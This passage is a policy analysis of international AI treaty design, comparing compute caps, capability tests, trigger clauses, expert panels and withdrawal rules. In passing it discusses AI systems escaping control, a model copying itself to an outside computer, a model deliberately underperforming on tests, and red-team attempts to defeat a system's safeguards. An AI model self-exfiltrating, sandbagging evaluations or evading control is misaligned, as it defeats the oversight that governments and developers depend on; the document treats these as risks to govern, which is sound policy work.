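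Drafters can deal with the disputes they foresee. The superintelligence agreement written by Aaron Scher and three colleagues sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of a finished model, so the second run above would be a clear breach. It also specifies two ways of counting operations and uses the higher figure. For disputes nobody foresees, the parties have to agree on who decides and what a developer may do in the meantime.

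### Four things a treaty could limit

| Limit on | Fears it answers best | How others would notice a breach | If the parties guessed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Loss of control, racing | Power use, chip records and inspections, often before training ends | They lose useful models, or a small model proves dangerous |
| Tested capabilities | Misuse, loss of control | Tests by people with access to the model, mostly after training | They stop harmless models, or test for the wrong ability |
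| Conduct, such as letting AI launch weapons | Accidents, escalation in a crisis | Whistleblowers, spying or an incident | They usually lose little, but dangers elsewhere continue |
| Harmful outcomes | Accidents and misuse with limited damage | The damage, if investigators can trace it | They respond too late |

Other states have a good chance of detecting a large breach of a limit on computing power. Scher and colleagues measure the computing power of data centres in H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. They think a centre equivalent to 100,000 H100s is hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find one equivalent to 10,000. Centres below 100 may be quite difficult to find. A numerical limit also leaves less to argue about than a phrase like "dangerous training". In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and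 neither had to persuade the other that a test just above the limit was fundamentally worse than one just below it. But a compute limit does little if the main danger comes from models already on sale, and a fixed limit becomes less effective as better algorithms let developers do more with the same computing power.

**Tested capabilities.** A capability limit is closer to the harm, so governments that disagree about compute can agree on it. Its weakness is the test it depends on. Luca Righetti argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. According to Scholefield and colleagues, he suggests starting from evidence that would convince a doubtful minister and working backwards. One of his hypothetical examples is a randomised trial of whether non-experts could create a biological weapon. Researchers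 would presumably have to use a harmless substitute, and a sceptic could then dispute whether the result applied to a real weapon.

**Conduct.** Rules on conduct need the least agreement about what AI is or how capable it will become, but they are hard to check. An inspector visiting a command centre can see an officer at a desk but not whether the officer ever overrules the computer. The protocol on blinding laser weapons has a similar gap, since it bans the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people but not research on them. A rule that keeps a person involved is a small burden when there is time to think. It is a larger burden in missile defence, where an armed force that obeyed the rule might lose a ship to a rival that didn't.

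**Harmful outcomes.** Governments could instead promise to prevent certain outcomes, or to pay for them. Suppose a state must pay for any blackout that an AI system under its jurisdiction causes, and that a $200 million safeguard would prevent a $1 billion blackout. If investigators can trace only one such blackout in ten to its source, the state expects to pay $100 million and has no financial reason to buy the safeguard. If they can trace three in ten, it expects to pay $300 million, so it buys the safeguard. The rule works whether the cause was a hacker, a faulty controller or a model that evaded control. But a promise to pay afterwards is worthless if the harm is irreversible.

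The earlier a rule applies, the sooner other states can see a breach, but the more the parties have to agree about how AI becomes dangerous. A treaty can combine several kinds of limit, as both drafts below do.

### The conditional treaty

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which any model above a compute threshold must be examined, and the result determines whether its development may continue. They don't give a figure for the threshold. National AI safety institutes would set and revise it, and would add other measures if compute proved too crude.

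Above the threshold, the institutes or other public bodies would test each model during its development, with access to at least some of its internal workings. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and management. Companies that rent out computing power would have to identify their customers and report how much each one uses. If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the state responsible would have to ensure that its development was paused. Ideally the treaty would cover military as well as civilian models. Unlike several rival drafts, it would not exempt an international laboratory.

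The treaty assumes very little about the source of the danger. An unacceptable risk may come from loss of control, another malfunction or malicious use, so a government that fears terrorists and one that fears runaway systems would both have reasons to sign. However, the treaty does assume that tests will identify a dangerous model while people can still stop it.

The proposal doesn't define "unacceptable", so the hidden disagreement resurfaces over what the word means. Other industries have put numbers on such words. The US nuclear regulator, for example, set a goal of less than one chance in 10,000 per year that a reactor's core will suffer damage. The institutes could ask developers for a "safety case", a structured argument that the risk stays below a stated level, but nobody has proposed a level that the US and China both accept. The UK institute has also said that current tests can't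 certify a system as safe.

The proposal is also unclear about what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. One sentence requires the institutes to be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. The next requires a pause if they determine that it does, which puts the burden on the institutes. Much of the evidence so far, including the 2025 tests of whether models could help with biological weapons, doesn't establish either. After a result like that, a wary government would pause the model under the first sentence, and a relaxed one would let it continue under the second.

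Secrecy makes this worse, because institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own country and would have to accept each other's results. American and Chinese institutes would then each judge their own country's models. When the paper appeared in 2025, China had no official institute, though researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work.

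If AI turns out to be fairly safe, this treaty costs its members some money and delays their work. If AI is very dangerous, whether the treaty protects them depends on how well the tests detect the danger.

### The training cap

Scher and colleagues start from one threat model. They think developers are on course to build a superintelligent system before anyone knows how to control it, and that this would plausibly cause human extinction. Since nobody can say in advance how much training is too much, they would have developers stop well short of the danger and wait, possibly for decades.

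The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. To make secret training impractical, it would also require owners to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one.

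Developers could still improve their models through better algorithms, so the draft also restricts research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make violations harder to detect. Running existing models and working on specific uses, such as diagnosing disease, would remain legal.

An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus, so each member would have a veto. A technical body under a director-general would track chips, run inspections and propose new thresholds. In urgent cases the director-general could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

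The draft's enforcement powers go far beyond those of the conditional treaty. If there is credible evidence that a state, including one that never signed, is trying to build superintelligence, any party could, as a last resort, sabotage the project, seize its chips or attack its data centres. The authors estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pact between the two countries would gain perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did. They therefore think a halt has to cover everyone.

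| | Conditional treaty | Training cap |
|---|---|---|
| Danger it assumes | Any unacceptable risk, from misuse to loss of control | Loss of control of a superintelligent system |
| Threshold | One, which the institutes choose | Approval above 10²² FLOP, a ban above 10²⁴ |
| Who decides | National AI safety institutes | The United States and China, with a technical body |
| If the evidence is unclear | The text is ambiguous | The ban stays in place |
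| Strongest response | The state responsible pauses the model | Other states may use force |

Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could support a halt without sharing their fear, because a halt would also slow mass unemployment, misuse and dangerous shifts in military power. That would be an incompletely theorised agreement, but the draft's preamble makes it needlessly harder to reach by declaring the parties alarmed that superintelligence "would lead to the deaths of all people". A government that wanted the cap to protect its labour market could accept the thresholds and still refuse to sign that statement. Negotiators could remove this obstacle by deleting the statement.

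The article on force is harder to separate from the threat model. Bombing a data centre to prevent extinction might be justified, but hardly anyone would authorise it to prevent unemployment. A sceptical government would also notice that the draft presumes guilt, since anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". This presumption means the parties don't have to argue about motives, which they could probably never settle, but it makes a technical breach possible grounds for an attack.

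The vetoes are a weakness even for governments that share the fear. A surprise inspection of a suspected site needs the Council's consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections on their own territory. The draft partly compensates with permanent inspectors at declared sites, protection for whistleblowers, and separate American and Chinese intelligence efforts.

If superintelligence is far off, the cap would deprive the world of many useful systems. The draft also assumes, as of August 2025, that running existing models can't do much to advance superintelligence. It warns that monitoring gets harder the longer capabilities advance before an agreement begins, and models have improved a great deal since that date.

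They also describe a gradual route that would begin with transparency and confidence-building and reach the full cap only as political will grew. A government that doubts the danger might accept the first steps, but it would have to consider what could oblige it to take the later ones.

### Writing a trigger

A trigger lets such a government accept a strong measure now on the understanding that it will apply only if something specific happens. Here is a short example for a treaty between two countries:

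> If each party's testing institute finds that a model copies itself to an outside computer in at least three of ten attempts at the agreed test, the party with jurisdiction over the developer shall suspend the model's training and release for 90 days. The suspension then ends unless both parties agree to extend it.

One party might want this clause because it fears a model that escapes its developers, and the other because it fears criminals who use such a model to spread an attack from computer to computer. The clause doesn't mention either fear.

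Suppose both parties consider a model tolerable if it succeeds in 10% of attempts and dangerous if it succeeds in 50%. The table shows the chance of a suspension, assuming the attempts are independent. The middle row describes a dangerous model that succeeds less often in the test because the evaluators used poor tools or the model did badly on purpose.

| Success rate in the test | Both institutes must find it | One institute is enough |
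|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 14% |
| 20% | 10% | 54% |
| 50% | 89% | 99.7% |

The estimated chance of a false alarm, in which the clause suspends a tolerable model, is about 1 in 200. The real chance is probably higher, because both institutes use the same test. If its designers accidentally left a password where the model could find it, both institutes could report the same wrong result. In that case the 90-day limit matters most, because it limits the loss from a mistaken suspension without requiring anyone to admit the mistake.

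When the test underestimates a dangerous model, the clause suspends it only one time in ten. Letting either institute trigger the suspension would raise that to just over half, but would also suspend 14% of tolerable models. A government that fears loss of control will want this second version, and one that fears losing its lead will want the first, so there is no neutral choice between them. Neither version helps if the model has already copied itself somewhere else.

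Suppose the foreign institute records six successes in ten attempts and the institute in the developer's own country records one. The clause would not take effect, because one institute's result is not enough. A country could therefore protect its companies by testing badly. But if one result were enough, a country could halt its rival's best project for three months on its own word. The parties could instead pause training and require both institutes to repeat the test together within 14 days, using the tools that gave the higher score. The higher score is the better guide because a failure may only reflect a poor set-up. OpenAI's voluntary pause of Astra lasted two weeks, so a pause of that length seems bearable.

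This addition would help only if foreign evaluators could test unreleased models, and either government might refuse to allow that. It also has to state what happens to training during the 14 days. Otherwise the parties would argue over who must act first, as Baruch and Gromyko did in 1946.

### "What exactly would the treaty say?"

Critics of an AI treaty often ask what it would say. Many supporters think this is a poor objection, because governments rarely know a treaty's text when they start negotiating. Trade negotiators begin with a wish for more trade and a few points they won't concede, and find out what is possible by bargaining. In nuclear diplomacy, on this account, governments shared one goal, avoiding nuclear war, and pursued it through many separate agreements, including limits on testing in 1963, on the spread of weapons in 1968, and on missiles and missile defences in 1972.

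There is good evidence that a treaty's details can be settled later. The Non-Proliferation Treaty left inspection procedures to later agreements between each country and the IAEA, and Scher and colleagues likewise leave many definitions to annexes. Supporters also see a warning in the pandemic agreement that governments proposed in 2021 and adopted in 2025. Countries wanted different things from it, including fairer access to vaccines, stronger supply chains and attention to animal health, and the final agreement contains few firm commitments. Supporters think it suffered from the lack of a shared goal, and that countries do have one for AI, which is that nobody should build superintelligence until it is safe.

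That goal is less clear than the nuclear one, because everyone would recognise a nuclear war but there is no agreed test for a safe superintelligence. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and no evaluator could test that ability by having the AI use it. Governments also didn't want a nuclear war, whereas some do want the most capable AI they can get. They might not be able to tell the system they hope for from the one they fear until somebody switched it on. A government mainly worried about terrorists, or about being shut out of the technology, doesn't have this goal.

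The nuclear record is also a mixed precedent. In 1946 the American and Soviet governments both said they wanted to eliminate nuclear weapons, but they reached no agreement. Two later treaties seem to have depended less on a common goal than on particular rules that governments could support for different reasons. The 1963 test ban suited people who feared fallout as well as officials who wanted to continue testing underground. The Non-Proliferation Treaty appealed to nuclear states that wanted no others to join them, and to states that wanted their neighbours to remain without nuclear weapons.

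This strengthens the case for starting talks, since governments wouldn't first have to agree on how dangerous AI is. It also makes the critics' question stronger than supporters admit. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, argues that agreement on abstract phrases such as "freedom of speech" is crucial when people write a constitution. But a country with a constitution usually has courts that decide what the phrases mean. Without such courts, two governments could sign a ban on "unsafe superintelligence" and both keep training their largest models, each sincerely believing that only the other's were unsafe.

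## Pooling evidence, revising the rules and leaving the treaty

If two governments each think only the other's models are unsafe, they could ask scientists to judge, but they would first have to agree on which scientists to ask. Two expert bodies already assess AI for governments. The United States government now backs neither, even though these bodies have no power to limit AI.

### Two expert bodies

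The *International AI Safety Report* began in 2023, when governments at a summit in Bletchley Park, Britain, asked for a shared account of what scientists know about advanced AI. More than 30 people write it, and an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations comments on the drafts. The writers decide which comments to use and recommend no policies. Bengio and colleagues list China among the countries that nominated advisers for the 2026 edition, but not the United States, which backed the first edition and declined to back the second.

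A yearly report goes out of date quickly, so the team added two short updates in late 2025. The first, which the Australian Department of Industry published as *First key update* (2025), covered capabilities, and the second covered risk management. According to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), the number of AI companies with risk management frameworks more than doubled that year, but it was uncertain how well the frameworks worked.

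The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a wider remit, which includes jobs, human rights and the environment. The General Assembly created it by consensus in August 2025. More than 2,600 people applied for its 40 places, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality. The United States and China have two each. The panel can't make or enforce rules. It is also barred from studying military AI, so it can't advise on human control of nuclear weapons, which Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima.

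The consensus broke down when the Assembly voted on the members in February 2026. Euronews (2026) reports a vote of 117 to 2, with China, Russia and European states in favour and the United States and Paraguay against. An American diplomat quoted in Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence". The diplomat was objecting to the UN's role, so a better choice of scientists would not have resolved the objection.

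The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote its preliminary report in about three months. In it, the panel warns that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. Negotiators may find its list of what scientists don't yet know more useful than this warning. For example, studies show that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but the size of the risk remains poorly understood. The panel also counted over 40 types of governance instrument and found only limited evidence of how well they work. It may write a separate brief on that question.

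A negotiator who finds the same warning in both reports shouldn't count it twice, because the reports aren't fully independent. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. Two other panel members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, are senior advisers to the report, and the panel cites it when describing the evidence dilemma.

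### What would make a rival believe them

Governments and scientists want different things from an expert body. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke, a former AI negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, explains that governments accept a body that responds to their priorities and political circumstances. But its findings are credible only if the experts are free to report what governments would rather not hear.

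Governments help choose the questions for reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), review the drafts and approve the summary line by line. A government that has approved a sentence will find it awkward to dispute later, but it also had the chance to weaken it. Each round of reports takes six to seven years. At Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, a fixed compute cap would become a million times looser in six years.

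The UN panel's reports on AI don't need government approval, so the panel can publish every year, but a government that dislikes a finding can say it had no part in it. Developing countries had wanted a modest channel for government guidance, which richer countries fiercely opposed. The founding resolution also left out the panel's rules of procedure because governments couldn't agree on them, so the panel's members have to write their own.

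Access to evidence may matter more to a rival than any of these rules. The countries that studied acid rain used comparable measurements and shared their data before most of them accepted limits. A few companies hold the best evidence about AI. The panel reports that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15%, and that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) points out that the panel warns about developers assessing their own systems but itself relies heavily on developers' evidence. A Chinese official could dismiss a finding based on an American company's tests, regardless of who sat on the panel.

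Critics also worry that companies or donors could capture an expert body. Four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms, according to Oweke. Its donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology sector. Tucker and colleagues complain that the panel has published neither the amounts donated nor its members' interests, though they stress that this isn't evidence of capture. One of those colleagues, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. In September, Ahmed reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic (*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, 2026).

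Conflicts of interest have known remedies. Panel members must already disclose their interests to the UN. The European Medicines Agency goes further and publishes its experts' declarations in a public database. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to do something similar, with a standing committee that can exclude a member from a topic and pooled funding that no single donor controls. Excluding everyone from industry would leave the panel less informed, since few outsiders have seen the most capable unreleased models.

 

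The choice of emphasis is a harder problem. Tucker and colleagues note that the preliminary report gives the most prominence to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which are the research interests of some of its best-known members. The report represents a "broad consensus" and doesn't show who disagreed with what. For a treaty, the disagreements would be worth publishing. Either government would find it difficult to dismiss a finding that both the American and the Chinese members accept. If the members split by nationality, negotiators should suspect that something other than the science divides them.

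### Testing together

Governments could also examine models jointly, and Bessent's proposed exchange of testing methods would be a first step. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lists leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of checking compliance. The extent of any leaks would depend on what the two countries share.

| What they share | What each learns | What each gives away |
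|---|---|---|
| Results on a model that anyone can download | Whether their testers measure the same thing | Almost nothing |
| Test questions and methods | How the rival judges danger | What it fears, and possibly how to do harm |
| Scores of unreleased models | How far along the rival is | How far along it is itself |
| Access to unreleased models | Whether the scores are honest | The model's abilities, and outputs that a rival could train on |

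The first row is a low-risk place to start. Suppose both institutes run the same hacking test on the same open model, and one reports a success rate of 30% and the other 60%. Because the model is identical, the gap must come from their methods or from chance, and they can find the cause. If they first found such a gap when testing a secret model, neither could tell poor testing from bad faith.

However, governments worry more about unreleased models than open ones. For unreleased models, the institutes could exchange only a pass or fail, which reveals less than a score. A rival that saw a model fail in March and its successor pass in June would still learn something about the pace of progress. Sharing test questions also makes them more likely to end up in training data.

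### Changing the limits

New evidence is of little use if a treaty can't change. Negotiators can allow for change in four main ways, which differ greatly in what happens to a government that disagrees.

| Method | Example | Time it takes | A party that disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework convention with later protocols | Ozone, 1985 and 1987 | Years | Can stay out of the protocol |
| Scheduled review | Miotti and Wasil's yearly meeting | Up to a year between meetings | Can block a change if the rules require consensus |
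| Vote that binds everyone | Montreal's adjustments | About a year | Must comply or withdraw |
| Fixed term | The US–Soviet START treaty, 15 years | Until the term ends | Can refuse to renew |

A framework convention sets aims and procedures and leaves binding limits to later protocols, so states can sign one while they still disagree about the danger. Binding limits were agreed two and a half years after the convention for ozone and five years after it for greenhouse gases, and the Kyoto Protocol then took a little over seven more years to come into force. Finke thinks AI moves too fast for this and would reverse the order, so that limits apply from the start and the parties decide later when to loosen them. That would avoid the delay, but it would also take away a framework convention's main attraction for governments that doubt the danger, which is that they can join without accepting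 binding limits.

Domestic law can change faster than a treaty because it can let one office set the compute threshold. Scholefield and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act lets the EU AI Office revise its threshold, and that President Biden's executive order gave the commerce secretary the same power. Few governments would give a foreign official that much power over their companies. Scher and his colleagues instead limit the number of states that must agree to a change, which suits the United States and China better than other states.

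Critics object that AI will outpace any of these procedures. A treaty could partly address this by tightening its limit automatically, for example by dividing its compute cap by three every year unless the parties vote otherwise. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, then after three years the cap would permit the equivalent of 37 times the original compute, compared with 1,000 times under a fixed cap. If they improve only 2.5-fold a year, the effective limit slowly tightens, and governments that want a looser cap have to win a vote to loosen it. An automatic schedule can't deal with a sudden discovery that makes small training runs dangerous. The parties would need an emergency power for that, such as the one Scher's draft gives its director-general, and even that would not help if they failed to notice the discovery.

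### Treaties with an expiry date

States often prefer temporary promises to permanent ones, even though permanent ones may seem more credible. In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos (2016) examined a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations' treaty collection, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. The typical agreement had a fixed term, as did just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80% of the economic ones. Of all the agreements sampled, 70% let a party withdraw, and 19% had an escape clause, which lets a party suspend an obligation in certain circumstances without leaving.

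Her earlier article, *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), explains fixed-length treaties as a kind of insurance. Suppose a government expects to gain 1 unit a year from a treaty for five years. For the ten years after that, it thinks a gain of 4 a year and a loss of 6 a year are equally likely. A 15-year treaty with no exit is worth 5 + (0.5 × 40) − (0.5 × 60) = −5, so the government refuses to sign. A five-year treaty that it can renew is worth 5 + (0.5 × 40) = 25, less the cost of negotiating the renewal, if its partner also wants to renew.

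Koremenos predicted that states would use fixed terms more when they face more uncertainty and dislike risk more, and less when fixed terms are burdensome. Her data strongly supported these predictions, but the data cover only agreements that states signed, so they can't show how many failed talks a fixed term would have rescued. Uncertainty about AI is great enough that her theory clearly supports a fixed term. However, a fixed term creates difficulties as its end approaches.

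### When to loosen a limit

Finke examines this question for a compute cap that the NATO countries and China have signed. Finke calls a condition for raising the cap a "relaxation condition" and gives four tests for it. It should be accurate, meaning that it is met only when the danger has really fallen, even though companies will work hard to satisfy its wording. The parties should be able to verify that it has been met. It should preserve enough sovereignty that a government with second thoughts can withdraw instead of cheating. Finally, it helps if earlier treaties have used something similar.

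| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium | The cap may outlast the danger |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High | Developers prepare for the expiry date |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium | Parties dispute which events qualify |
| No AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low | Weaker models may be safe when stronger ones aren't |
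| A global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low | It needs unprecedented cooperation |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Nobody has agreed how much is enough |
| Conditions written later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium | The parties may never agree on them |

The grades are Finke's own judgements. Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, on the assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Governments that fear it less would care more about the other three, which would make a plain time limit look better.

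"Preparedness" covers both safety research and society's ability to cope. One way to judge it is to have a council of experts estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the agreement. (As printed, Finke's rule would end the agreement if it made extinction much less likely, which is presumably a mistake.) Governments might not accept the council's estimate, because some would be more cautious than the experts and others less, and a government worried about unemployment would think the council had assessed the wrong risk.

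The parties could ask for a technical result instead. They might require a mathematical proof that a system meets its safety requirements, but many developers consider that out of reach. They could require a system that resists attempts to make it produce harmful material. In one study that Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours on a system and none of them defeated it on all ten test cases. When the developers opened a challenge to the public, several people defeated it on all ten within five days. The parties could also require a model whose outputs researchers can fully explain from its internal workings, but there is no agreed test for this.

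One database counted 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. The parties could wait for such figures to fall before lifting the cap, and this condition would be easier to check. But anyone who wanted to keep the cap could stage incidents, and a safe year under the cap would reveal little about what would happen without it.

Finke therefore recommends leaving the conditions for raising the cap open at first. The cap would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions, which would have to address AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the cap by two years or end it. Any party could withdraw earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

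This plan gives negotiators time to learn, but it favours whoever wants the cap to end. A government that rejects every proposed condition and refuses the extension can end the cap after five years, without anyone having shown that AI is safer. If the cap continued by default, a single cautious government could keep it forever. Even if negotiators postpone the conditions, they still have to decide who bears the burden of proof when they choose the default.

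### Why four months

Finke derives the notice period from a scenario in which a country outside the treaty, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts to build a data centre. The members need to be free of the cap before that country catches up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so Finke chooses that as the notice period. This is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau (2010) studied in *Exit, No Exit*.

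The calculation assumes that members detect the construction on the first day. If they detect it two months late, they stay bound for two months after the building is finished, although the newcomer would still have to train its model. Construction may also get faster.

There is also a case for a longer notice period. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (Peacock et al., 2020) discusses the theory that withdrawal clauses reduce free-riding, especially when the notice period is long. A state joins more readily if it can leave, and a long notice period gives the others time to respond before it gains anything by leaving. A four-month period protects members against a newcomer, but it also lets a member that has quietly prepared its data centres start a huge training run soon after giving notice. Good monitoring would ease both problems because members would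 see construction by a newcomer or another member much earlier.

### If the treaty doesn't mention leaving

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 agreement unrelated to the ozone convention, supplies rules for treaties that lack their own. The United States has never ratified it, but lawyers widely regard its main rules as binding on all states by custom. Under Article 54, a treaty can end, or a party can leave, as the treaty provides or at any time if all the parties consent. Under Article 56, a party can't leave a treaty with no exit clause unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave.

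Under Article 62, a party can rely on a fundamental change of circumstances only if nobody foresaw it, the original circumstances were an essential basis for the party's consent, and the change will "radically" transform the obligations it still has to perform.

If a compute cap has no exit clause and most scientists agree ten years later that AI is safe, a government that wants to leave would have a weak case under Article 62. It could argue that fear of AI was the basis of its consent, but the negotiators would surely have foreseen that AI might turn out to be safe. The obligation would also be the same as before, only less useful. Finke thinks the most likely case for Article 62 is a non-member that is about to overtake the members, but that case has the same weakness because people are already predicting it. A government that expects to change its mind about AI should insist on an exit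 clause rather than rely on the general law.

### Exploiting a flexible treaty

Each provision for loosening or leaving a treaty gives governments another way to escape an inconvenient promise. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under a clause that allowed withdrawal after extraordinary events, citing the threat from terrorists and hostile states. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many governments still don't recognise the withdrawal. But governments can also escape a strict treaty by secretly breaking it. The Soviet Union did this with the Biological Weapons Convention while remaining a party to it. An exit clause at least gives a government a reason to announce what it is doing.

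Trade agreements offer a better answer, which is to let countries suspend a promise at a cost agreed beforehand. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2003) models these escape clauses. Suppose keeping a promise costs a government 2 units in a normal year and 10 in a crisis. If suspending the promise costs 1, the government will suspend it every year. If suspending it costs 15, the government will never do so, and in a crisis it may leave the agreement altogether. If suspending it costs 5, the government will do so only in a crisis.

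The price is harder to set for AI than for tariffs, because a country that suspends a compute cap for a year keeps the model it trained and whatever its engineers learned, while a country that raises a tariff for a year keeps little after lowering it. If the model and the knowledge are worth 20 units, a price of 5 is far too low even in a normal year, and the other parties would have to demand more than 20 or require the country to give up the model. The country could hand over or delete the weights, but its engineers would still know how to train another model.
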